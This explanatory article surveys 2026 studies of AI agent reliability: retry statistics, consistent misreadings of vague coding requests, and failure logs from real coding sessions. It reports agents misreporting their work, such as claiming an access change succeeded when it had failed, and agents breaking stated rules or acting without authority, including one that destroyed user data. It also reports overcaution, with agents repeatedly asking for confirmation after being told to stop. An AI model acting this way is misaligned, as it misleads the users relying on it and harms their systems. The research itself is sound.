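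The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Models with similar averages could behave very differently over repeated attempts:

| Model | Average attempt | At least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |
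| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 38 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model. The researchers reported that it solved 17.6% of tasks every time, but they used the shortcut formula, which counts a task solved in 19 of 20 tries as about a third of a task solved every time. Kimi-K3 actually solved 68 tasks (13.4%) every time. Claude Opus 5 did best on this measure, with 241 tasks (47.5%).

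GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but their failures call for different responses. About 70% of Astra's failed attempts were at tasks it never solved, so a user would probably have to change something. For Kimi-K3 the share was 14%, so simply trying again had a reasonable chance of working.

These figures assume a fresh start, because the researchers restored the company's records before each attempt. At work, the changes made by a failed attempt remain, so someone who retries may first have to undo them. In 43% of the failures the researchers analysed, the agent had changed or added something it shouldn't have.

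### Recognising the attempt that worked

Kimi-K3's 93.9% only helps users who can identify a successful attempt. A user who runs every task 20 times and chooses a result at random will be right 57.4% of the time, the same as with one attempt. Choosing the most common result is better if the correct result is more common than any one wrong result. If 6 of 20 attempts succeed, the correct result is the most common when the 14 failures all differ, but not when they are all the same.

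The agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether an attempt succeeded. Of nearly 80,000 failed attempts, 85% ended with a normal sign-off. In one, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for permission to make changes. The agent tries to grant it, gets an error because the employee already has some access, and then tells him it has updated his access.

He will find out the next time he tries to change something, but other failures are harder to notice. In another attempt, a customer asks for more time to pay a $210 insurance bill. She has already had two extensions in the past year, the most her type of account allows. The agent looks this up and grants a third anyway. She got what she asked for, so she has no reason to try again, and the insurer bears the consequences of the mistake.

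### Eight attempts at an audit

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work that accounting firms give to junior auditors. In each of the 45 tasks, the model got the files of an invented company and a spreadsheet to fill in, for example by checking recorded sales against orders, invoices and shipping records. Each model attempted every task eight times. Licensed auditors designed or revised about ten checks for each spreadsheet, and an attempt passed only if it met all of them.

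Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69.2% of the time:

| Number of attempts | At least one passes | All pass | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | $3.30 |
| 2 | 79% | 60% | $6.60 |
| 4 | 84% | 50% | $13.20 |
| 8 | 87% | 44% | $26.40 |

The second attempt adds 10 points, and the last four together add only 3. The gains shrink because the remaining failures are increasingly on tasks that the model rarely or never gets right. Difficulty varied widely between kinds of spreadsheet. Averaged over all the models, 94.5% of attempts passed on checking that the list of accounting entries was complete, but only 4.2% passed on tasks about money owed by customers.

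Even the failures were mostly correct, which makes them hard to spot. Claude Opus 5.5's spreadsheets met 95.8% of the checks on average. An accountant with eight versions of a spreadsheet may have to find the one wrong figure in each, and could easily spend longer on that than the 11 minutes the model took to produce one version. The auditors on the project estimated that filling in a spreadsheet by hand takes between two and twelve hours, so carefully reviewing one draft may still save time, but reviewing eight is less attractive.

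For GPT-6 Astra, paying for more reasoning worked better than paying for more attempts. At the medium reasoning setting, one attempt cost $2.96 and passed 43.6% of the time. Three attempts cost $8.88, and at least one passed 65% of the time. A single attempt at the highest setting cost $8.27 and passed 71.1% of the time. It took about as long as the three medium attempts together, and the user didn't have to work out which of three results was right.

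Huang and colleagues also had models correct spreadsheets that randomly chosen models had finished. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share that passed from 28.9% to 62.2%, but it reached 69.2% when it started from a blank template. GPT-6 Astra reached 33.3% by correcting and 43.6% from a blank template. Each model made only one correction per task, so the 7-point difference for Claude amounts to about three spreadsheets and could be chance. These results give little evidence that correcting a bad draft works better than starting again.

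### Mistakes that come back

Some failures on clear tasks have little to do with chance. On *DMAIC-Bench*, the test of analytical work in several stages, 13 models solved between 23% and 37% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and between 10% and 29% in all three. In one group of 18 tasks, a check partway through shows that a manufacturing process is unstable, which makes the usual measure of its quality invalid. The agent should then change its plan.

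Eleven of the 13 models failed to solve any of these 18 tasks three times running. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the agent calculated the invalid measure anyway. (The scoring is strict, because an agent loses credit for making the calculation even if it leaves the result out of its report.)

The standard instructions didn't mention that an agent could stop early and still get credit. When the researchers added this, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision after 79% of failed checks, up from 23%. But it also became too cautious, and its correct decisions after successful checks fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decisions after failed checks did not improve. The added instruction was only a partial fix, but it changed behavior that GPT-6 Astra had probably repeated through many plain retries, because the original request gave it no reason to act differently.

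### The largest value in a mixed list

Richter and Papadakis studied what happens when the missing information is part of the task. In their mixed-list example, the intended result is the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote functions that return the largest number, whole or decimal. Given the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, these functions return 7.5 instead of 5.

In semantic collapse, repeated attempts to write a program from an underspecified request all follow the same reading. The collapse is benign if the user intended that reading and detrimental otherwise. The user can't tell which from the programs alone, because they agree in both cases.

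To detect collapse, the researchers had to decide when two programs count as the same. Comparing their text would not work, because programs written differently can behave the same way. In coding runs collected by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model's attempts at the same task had typically diverged by the fifth token. One function might go through the list item by item while another removes the text items first and then takes the maximum, and both would return 7.5.

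Richter and Papadakis therefore grouped programs by what they do. Two programs P and Q belong to the same group if they give the same output for every input x in a set of test inputs T:

P(x) = Q(x) for every x in T.

A function that returned 5 for the list above would start a second group. The choice of inputs matters. The list 3, 5, "pear" would not separate the two readings, because both give 5. In the main experiments, the researchers used the inputs from each benchmark's tests.

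The procedure takes one program at a time from the model, runs it and compares its outputs with those of earlier programs. It stops as soon as a program behaves differently, because the model has then produced more than one behaviour, which may reflect more than one reading of the task. If the agreed number of programs all behave alike, the task counts as collapsed.

### How many matching programs are enough

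Ten matching programs might only mean that the eleventh would have been different. The researchers use a standard probability argument to work out how large that risk is. Suppose that each new program has a chance ε of behaving differently from the group. The chance that k programs in a row all fail to show this is (1 − ε)^k. To keep it down to a small value δ, the number of programs has to be

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

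To be 95% confident that the chance of a different program is at most 1%, we set δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.01. Then k is log(0.05) / log(0.99), or about 300 programs. The main experiments used ten. If all ten agree, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a different program is at most 26%. With 25 matching programs, that limit falls to 11%.

The rule is only about the model's consistency, not what the user wants. If a model never interprets the request as asking for the largest whole number, 300 matching functions will all return 7.5. More attempts make us surer that the model has one reading, but not that this reading is right.

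### Clear wording against 24 extra attempts

The main tests used MBPP, a set of 378 short Python problems, in its original wording and in three vaguer versions. One version is ambiguous, one leaves out a requirement, and one contains requirements that contradict each other. Richter and Papadakis also used vague versions of 164 short functions from HumanEval and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. A program was correct if it passed the original problem's tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

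| Task set | Vague wording, one attempt | Vague wording, at least once in 25 | Original wording, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 44.0% | 52.1% | 79.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 39.1% | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 12.9% | 22.0% | 79.7% |
| HumanEval | 87.9% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.5% | 39.0% | 30.8% |

On ambiguous MBPP tasks, 24 extra attempts added only 8.1 points, 5.1 of them from the first four. If every task had had the same 44% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Clear wording added 35.7 points without any extra attempts.

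Retries also added few points with the original wording, raising the rate only from 79.7% to 85.2%. But there were fewer failures to fix, and the extra attempts solved about 27% of the clear tasks that a first attempt would have failed, compared with about 14% of the ambiguous ones.

On the other two sets, 25 attempts at the vague version did better than one attempt at the original. The wording mattered less there. Many LiveCodeBench problems are hard, and retrying a hard problem can help. Both sets also include examples of inputs and the correct outputs, which the researchers think made up for some of the missing information. This suggests that adding an example to a vague request could help. For the mixed list, the user could add that 3, 7.5, "pear", 5 should give 5, which rules out the reading that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept using.

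Generating one program for each of the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1.30. Generating ten per problem cost $13.04, and 25 per problem cost $32.60. The 300 per problem that the 1% rule requires would cost over $391. On the ambiguous tasks, going from one attempt to 25 cost about a dollar for each additional task solved, while the tasks solved on the first attempt cost less than a cent each.

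A dollar may be a good price for a working program when tests can find the one good program among 25, as they did in the benchmark. A user who made a vague request would have to read or run all 25. Larger tasks also cost far more per attempt, and subscribers have to fit their retries into a usage allowance. If the user knows what the request left out, adding a sentence to supply it takes less money, less checking and less of the allowance than retrying.

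### Ten programs that agree and are wrong

If a model detected two possible meanings in a request, we might expect its answers to show both. Several methods depend on this. Some choose the most common result from many attempts, some treat agreement as a sign that a program is correct, and others treat disagreement as a sign that the request is vague.

Disagreement among a model's programs is a useful warning, but many vague tasks produce none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed 2.8 times as much on average with vague wording as with the original wording. Yet all ten programs behaved identically on 50–73% of the vague MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of vagueness.

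Detrimental collapse affected 23–55% of the vague MBPP tasks, compared with 10–16% of the originals. The results for GPT-4.1-mini make it possible to work out how often agreement was misleading:

| Task set | All ten programs agree | All ten agree and are wrong | Share of unanimous results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
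| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval, vague | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |

On ambiguous tasks, ten matching programs were about as likely to be wrong as right. Agreement was a much better sign of correctness on the vague HumanEval tasks, which include examples. Users can't rely on agreement unless they know how vague their request is, and if they knew that, they would probably have clarified it already.

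A detrimental collapse can come from a repeated bug as well as a misreading, because the definition requires only that the programs behave alike and all fail the tests. Repeated bugs probably explain many of the LiveCodeBench cases, where 18–32% of the original problems collapsed on a wrong answer and vaguer wording made almost no difference. The rise on MBPP is better evidence of misreading, because the problems stayed the same and only the wording changed. But the original MBPP wording isn't a perfect baseline, since the mixed-list problem and several others were vague from the start.

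The model isn't always to blame, because there may be no program that satisfies contradictory requirements. The user still has ten copies of a program that does something other than what they asked for.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, helped a little. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP problems, going from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate of detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because a task stops counting as collapsed as soon as one program behaves differently, even if that program is also wrong.

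Writing more tests doesn't reliably expose the problem. A model that has overlooked a possible reading may also overlook the inputs that would reveal it. The researchers had a model generate 1,000 test inputs for each task and regrouped Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs. On most of the vague sets, slightly more tasks collapsed on a wrong answer than before, because the generated inputs were worse at separating the programs. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where the number fell by about half.

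### Questions about the wrong detail

In ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, the model writes several programs. If they behave differently, it asks the user a clarifying question about the difference, adds the answer to the request, and writes a new set. When all the programs behave the same way, it returns one of them. Richter and Papadakis tested this method with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who knew what the program should do.

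The questions raised the success rate on ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. On incomplete tasks, the rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3%. Without questions, at least one of 25 attempts succeeded on 48.4% of the ambiguous tasks and 44.7% of the incomplete ones, but a user would reach those rates only by picking a correct program whenever there was one. Asking questions led to higher final success rates and left the user with a single result, although the method also generates many programs along the way.

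However, the same model solved 75.8% of the original problems on its first attempt. Much of the remaining gap comes from tasks on which the method never asked the right question. On 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, the first programs all behaved in the same wrong way, so the method found no difference to ask about and gave the user a wrong program without asking anything.

Disagreement can also lead to a question about an unimportant detail. Suppose all ten functions for the mixed list return the largest number of either kind, but some return nothing for an empty list and others stop with an error. The model will ask what to do with an empty list. After the user answers, all the new functions handle empty lists properly but still return 7.5. The functions now agree, so the model asks no more questions.

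Detrimental collapse therefore became more common as the conversations went on, rising from 37.3% of the ambiguous tasks after one question to 48.7% by the end. The other 51.3% succeeded, so all the conversations ended in agreement, though nearly half of them on the wrong program.

Results were worst for contradictory requests, where the success rate rose only from 11.2% to 13.8% and 86.2% of the tasks ended with matching wrong programs. On the vague HumanEval tasks, questions raised the rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, almost as high as the 84.1% for the original wording.

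The weakness is that the model asks only when its programs disagree. It could instead look for gaps in the request and ask what counts as the largest value, even if all its programs gave the same answer. Richter and Papadakis suggest methods that search for different readings but didn't test any. A user can similarly ask the model to list several possible interpretations before it writes anything. The user might then spot a wrong one, but the list would omit any reading the model didn't consider.

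### Short functions, artificial gaps and older models

These results come from short Python functions and competition problems, which are very different from writing a report or repairing a large program. The gaps in the vague tasks are also artificial. Experts checked these tasks, but real users may leave out other things or give more context. The simulated user may also have been more helpful than a real one.

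MBPP is old and public, so its problems may have been in the models' training data, and the models may have learned a particular answer to each. That could make them look more consistent than they would be on a new request. Training on the problems can't explain all of the consistency, because models also wrote matching wrong programs for LiveCodeBench problems, which were published after their training data ended.

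All three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) now have more capable successors, which may choose the intended reading more often. The successors also seem to vary less from one attempt to the next on short functions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* includes a test with five attempts at each HumanEval problem in its original wording. GPT-6 Astra solved 94.8% of the problems on an average attempt and 94.5% on all five, while Claude Opus 5 solved 95.2% and 94.5%. A plain retry would add almost nothing on these problems. If newer models are just as consistent when they misread a vague request, retrying will be even less useful than it was for the models that Richter and Papadakis tested.

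Results can vary more on longer tasks. In runs collected by Bjarnason and colleagues, allowing five attempts instead of one raised an agent's success rate by as much as 24.9 points, though those tasks were fairly clear. On the vague tasks in AM-Bench, the experiment on incomplete instructions, retries helped when goals were ambiguous but never when rules were missing.

Richter and Papadakis expect the problem to be worse in complex projects, mainly because every extra attempt costs more. The AM-Bench results suggest that this depends on what information is missing from the request. An agent that explores files and tools may find a clue to the user's goal on one attempt and miss it on another, so retrying can help. But if a rule exists only in the user's head, the agent can't find it on any attempt until the user states it.

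## What logs of real coding sessions show

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what to leave out of a request. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of developers at work, where nobody had planned the omissions. They examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 failures that the developer had objected to. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these failures and had broken a rule the developer had stated in 38%.

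### Finding failures in chat logs

The sessions come from 1,639 public code projects and date from September 2024 to April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, the developer used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, the developer used a command-line agent, usually Claude Code. Most sessions were short, with developers sending a median of three messages in editors and five in Claude Code.

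GPT-5.4 read each whole session and listed the episodes in which the agent had not done what the developer asked or meant. An episode counted only if GPT-5.4 supported it with quotations and the developer had corrected the agent or complained. The study therefore has no record of bad code that developers silently deleted or mistakes they never noticed.

This first pass produced 29,896 candidates. The researchers read 100 and found two recurring errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes criticised behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, and it sometimes assumed that an agent had skipped a step because the log didn't show it. So they had GPT-5.4 check every candidate against its quotations, which removed 46% of them. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the whole procedure on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes,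 compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, with a similar mix of failures.

GPT-5.4 also labelled the kind of failure in each episode, its cause, how much damage it did and whether anyone fixed it. Its labels matched the experts' labels 84% of the time for the kind of failure and 72% of the time for the cause. The two experts agreed with each other on the cause in 65% of cases. A chat log often shows that something failed without showing why, so the figures on causes are rougher than the rest.

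### Misread requests and broken rules

In one session, a developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built an infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the reader scrolls, and described it as pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. Both designs break a long list into parts, so both fit the request, but the developer apparently expected pages with controls for moving between them.

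Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misreadings to a gap of this kind, where the developer hadn't said how something should behave or how much of the project to change. Other misreadings followed clear messages. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The developer had only asked for an explanation, so adding detail to the question wouldn't have been an obvious remedy.

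Misreadings were the second most common kind of failure. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
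| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Used a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% |

An unclear request was a cause in only 15.4% of all episodes. In nearly three-quarters of the broken-rule episodes, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

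The 38% is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often agents break rules, so it doesn't necessarily contradict AM-Bench, where agents followed explicit rules in 98.7% of runs. A developer may state a dozen rules in a long session, and breaking one of them is enough to produce an episode. Broken rules are also probably overrepresented because, as Tang and colleagues point out, developers naturally complain about them but may fix a small bug without mentioning it.

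Unclear requests were a cause in 17.7% of episodes in editors and 11.2% on the command line, while broken rules appeared in 32.3% of episodes in editors and 49.5% on the command line. Developers tend to give command-line agents larger tasks and supervise them less closely, which gives the agents more opportunities to break a rule. However, the two groups also used different agents for different work, so the setting may not explain the gap.

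When an agent misreports its work, any other failure becomes harder to catch. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the next thing the developer tried failed because a database column was missing. The agent in the pagination example also misreported its work when it described its infinite scroll as pagination. A developer who trusted that description would have had no reason to check.

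### Damage and repairs

In 90.5% of episodes, the failure made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust but didn't damage the project or any other system. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent did something it had no authority to do. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the login service in a way that replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed user data. The agent then prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again.

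The split between lost effort and minor damage is uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Tang and colleagues argue that serious damage was rare because developers caught mistakes before they spread, which will be harder to do when agents work for hours in the background.

Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible resolution in the log. Others may also have been resolved, because a developer whose problem is solved often moves on to the next task. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after a correction from the developer in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure is low partly because the study doesn't count an episode if the agent fixes its own mistake before anyone complains.

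After a session with at least one failure, the next session on the same project also had a failure 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Starting a new conversation can clear out a bad draft, but it doesn't make a project easier or change how someone writes requests. The researchers didn't compare developers who restarted with developers who carried on, so this isn't evidence against restarting.

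### Changes over time

Failure episodes per 100 developer messages fell by about 0.8 a month between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of this decline may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, which had about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors.

Faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell as a share of failures, while broken rules and misreported work rose. The share of misreadings fell slightly overall but showed no clear trend when the researchers looked at editors and the command line separately. Misreadings therefore seem to have declined at about the same pace as failures in general, while plain coding errors declined faster. This modestly supports the idea that failures caused by missing information persist longer than those caused by a lack of skill.

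*Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one codebase written entirely by AI, found that the developer corrected the agent much less often than developers did in an earlier set of editor chats. The study suggests that agents may have become better at following instructions, but with only one project, it's hard to tell whether that or the developer's habits explain the difference.

### Corrections in half of all turns

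*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of more recent logs that the researchers keep adding to. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers installed a tool from Entire.io that stores each conversation with the commit (a saved set of changes to a project) it led to. This lets the researchers work out which lines the agent wrote and which of them the developer kept. The two studies aren't fully independent, because 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used came from the first release of *SWE-chat*.

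In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the dataset, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, after it had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of turns, far more than the 5 failures per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown once even if the developer complained about it several times, and discarded doubtful cases. Baumann and colleagues labelled every message separately and told the labelling model to lean towards pushback when a message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken". Their definition of pushback also includes users changing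 direction mid-task, which isn't the agent's fault.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the messages. On a test set, it correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time, while two people doing the same task agreed 94% of the time. The 50% is best read as a rough measure of how much steering agents need, not as the share of requests they get wrong.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using sessions from outside public coding projects. Half of its 16,000 sessions come from a company's internal AI assistant, and a quarter from *SWE-chat*. Users sent more than one message in 75.9% of sessions, and 38.7% of those sessions contained an explicit correction. The researchers searched for corrections using typical phrases, so they would have missed unusually worded ones.

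### How frequent correction and success fit together

Despite all this pushback, 87.5% of the *SWE-chat* sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the scores, and two people who rated 100 sessions by hand put 88 of them at 50 or above. But a score from 50 to 69 means only that the agent made real progress, with an important part left unfinished or with a known defect. The average score was 73.2.

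The two results are compatible because developers push back on individual steps, while the success score covers the whole session. A developer might send eight messages, four of them corrections, and still finish with a working feature. The most common type of user in the dataset had a stable goal and kept making precise corrections to how the agent carried it out, so correcting the agent seems to be an ordinary part of the work for these users.

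Developers can also discard code they don't want. Commits included 59.4% of the lines agents wrote. Users deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote about 8%. When the researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, 92 hadn't reappeared in the commit in any form. A developer can discard two lines out of five and still be happy with the rest, although keeping a line doesn't prove it was right.

Developers kept only 44.3% of the code in the April version of the dataset. Better models may explain some of the increase since then, but the dataset also more than tripled in size and now covers a wider range of agents and projects.

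A stricter definition of success gives much lower rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and doesn't depend on people volunteering their logs. A session counted as a verified success only if the user achieved their goal and the log contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or explicit confirmation. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28–33% were verified successes. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%.

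Many of the unverified sessions probably went well, since someone who only wanted an explanation would leave no tests or commits behind. The gap still shows how much a reported success rate depends on how success is defined. A model rated each user's expertise partly on how precisely they framed their instructions, so some of the experts' advantage may come from clear requests rather than knowledge of the subject.

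### What the extra work costs

Baumann and colleagues calculated the cost of each session per 100 committed lines:

| Who wrote the committed code | Median cost per 100 lines | Median time per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (more than 99%) | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| Person and agent together | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| Person only, with the agent helping in other ways | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

When the agent wrote nearly everything, 100 committed lines took a median of 2.7 million tokens, including text that the model processed again. The researchers conclude that working together is the most efficient approach, but their comparison favors it because they divide the cost by all committed lines, including those the person typed without using tokens. If the person wrote half of them, the $0.92 paid for only 50 lines of agent code, or $1.84 per 100. The timings also leave out work the person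 did before or after the session.

These figures don't show how much a single correction costs. Users pushed back in about 46% of turns regardless of who wrote the code, so more frequent pushback can't explain why sessions where the agent wrote all the code cost more. Discarded work does add to the cost, since only 59.4% of the agent's lines survive and it therefore writes about 168 lines for every 100 the developer keeps.

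In the data from Lv and colleagues, agents used tools about 99 times on average in sessions with several user messages, compared with about 10 times in sessions with one. Bigger tasks must account for some of the difference. For a professional paying by the token, waiting may cost more than the tokens. At $30 an hour, 10.7 minutes of waiting costs $5.35, about twice the $2.71 spent on tokens.

### Correcting, restarting and giving up

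One developer in *SWE-chat* asked for an update to a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the developer interrupted it and sent the same request again. Retrying was reasonable because the request was clear and the agent had not followed it.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode so it could start the work, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool use. At that point, the developer has seen the plan and the agent hasn't changed any code, so asking for a plan first is an easy way to catch a misreading early, at least for someone who knows enough to judge the plan.

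Developers' accounts are consistent with the logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted agents to pause, whereas Claude Code asked a question in about 3% of turns in *SWE-chat*.

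The survey also covers choices that barely show up in logs. Of the developers surveyed, 38% didn't use an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. 37% often restarted sessions that became too long or confused, and 39% reported hitting a usage limit before finishing a task. Even so, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

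Inexperienced users were more likely to give up. In Anthropic's data, a session counted as troubled if the log showed clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without getting any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Those who kept going often got something useful, since even novices at least partly succeeded in 60% of troubled sessions. But only 4% of novices' troubled sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'.

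Stating known objections at the start could avoid some of these corrections. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this by replaying 89 recorded sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a simulated version of the original developer. In some replays, the agent had instructions to repeat whatever the real developer had objected to, such as committing every change without asking which ones to include. In others, it had instructions to avoid those actions. The researchers scored each replay by

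score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where s is the percentage of the developer's goals that the agent met, n_real is the number of follow-up messages the real developer sent, and n_sim is the number the simulated developer sent. An agent that met 60% of the goals after two follow-ups, when the real developer had needed five, would score 120.

The agent that avoided the objections did better on 52 tasks, did worse on 23 and tied on the other 14. Developers' objections therefore seem to have been about things that affected the result or how much steering the agent needed. However, the agent had the benefit of hindsight, and a developer can only warn an agent about objections they can foresee. With three simpler kinds of simulated user, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

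Kim and colleagues also ran 58 of the sessions with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The models met 58–65% of the developers' goals on average, after six or seven follow-up messages, so newer models still need steering. These sessions are harder than usual because the researchers chose only those in which the original developer had objected to something.

Detailed opening requests seemed to help some models more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 65% of the goals whether the opening request was detailed or brief, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna met 62% with detailed requests and 55% with brief ones. The detailed and brief requests were for different tasks, so this only weakly suggests that stronger models handle brief requests better.

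### Who is missing from the logs

All the developers in *SWE-chat* chose to record and publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Companies with private code and old, poorly documented systems may have quite different experiences. The logs that Tang and colleagues studied have the same limitation, because they also come from public projects whose developers shared their conversations.

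A bigger problem for the success figures is that *SWE-chat* mostly misses sessions in which the developer gave up. *AgentLogs* (2026), which introduces another collection of agent logs, criticises the dataset for including a session only if the developer commits the record of it. Nobody knows what share of all sessions is missing, but Baumann and colleagues estimate the effect by supposing that developers abandoned some share and giving those sessions a score of zero. If the missing share were 10%, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9, and if it were 30%, the average would fall to 51.2. By the same reasoning, the share of sessions scoring at least 50 would fall from 87.5% to about 79% or 61%.

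Both sets of logs, like users' own accounts, omit misreadings that nobody noticed. The 27% is therefore the share of misreadings among failures that a fairly expert group of people noticed and complained about. It doesn't measure how often a model misreads people who are less able to check its work.

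## Usage limits on ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions

Developers who correct an agent in half of all turns need a ChatGPT or Claude subscription with enough usage to cover the corrections. Programs that send requests directly to a model have rate limits instead, usually set per minute. After reaching a limit, a program can often continue in a few seconds, but a subscriber may have to wait days.

### Caps per minute for programs

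Programs send requests to the models through an API, an interface between pieces of software. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists per-minute caps on requests, on the tokens a program sends and on the tokens the model writes. The caps apply to a whole organisation, so one script that sends too many requests can hold up everyone else's work. A program that exceeds a cap gets error 429, "Too Many Requests", and the time it should wait. Such caps exist partly to stop attackers from flooding the service, according to OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits*.

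A per-minute cap doesn't let a program send a whole minute's requests at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that capacity refills continuously up to a maximum, rather than resetting every minute. A limit of 60 requests per minute might also be enforced as one request per second, so a program that sends ten requests in the same second could get errors even though it has used only a sixth of its quota for the minute.

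Resending a failed request immediately can prolong the problem, because failed requests also count towards the limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* recommends waiting for the time given in the error message. If there isn't one, the program should wait longer after each failure, usually twice as long, a method called exponential backoff. A program that starts with one second would wait 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, or 31 seconds over five retries. It should also add a small random delay to each wait, so that programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry together.

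OpenAI's software libraries automatically retry some errors, so developers who add their own retries may send more requests than they expect. If a library makes up to three attempts per call and a developer's loop makes the call three times, one failing call can become nine requests, all of which count towards the limit. Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, warns developers that a retry may produce a second answer and a second charge.

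Triton AI recommends retrying after error 429. Error 400 normally means that something is wrong with the request itself, and in that case Triton AI recommends retrying only if the developer changes the request first. A misread request is more like error 400, except that the user gets no error message.

### Allowances for subscribers

Claude's main paid plans have a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. Anthropic says the five-hour period starts with the user's first message. Someone who starts at 9:00 and runs out at 10:30 can continue at 14:00, provided they haven't used up the weekly allowance. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time assigned to the account. Claude's website, desktop app and coding agent all use the same allowance.

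OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent, and Work, its agent for longer tasks such as research and reports. According to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, subscribers with both limits need usage left under each to continue.

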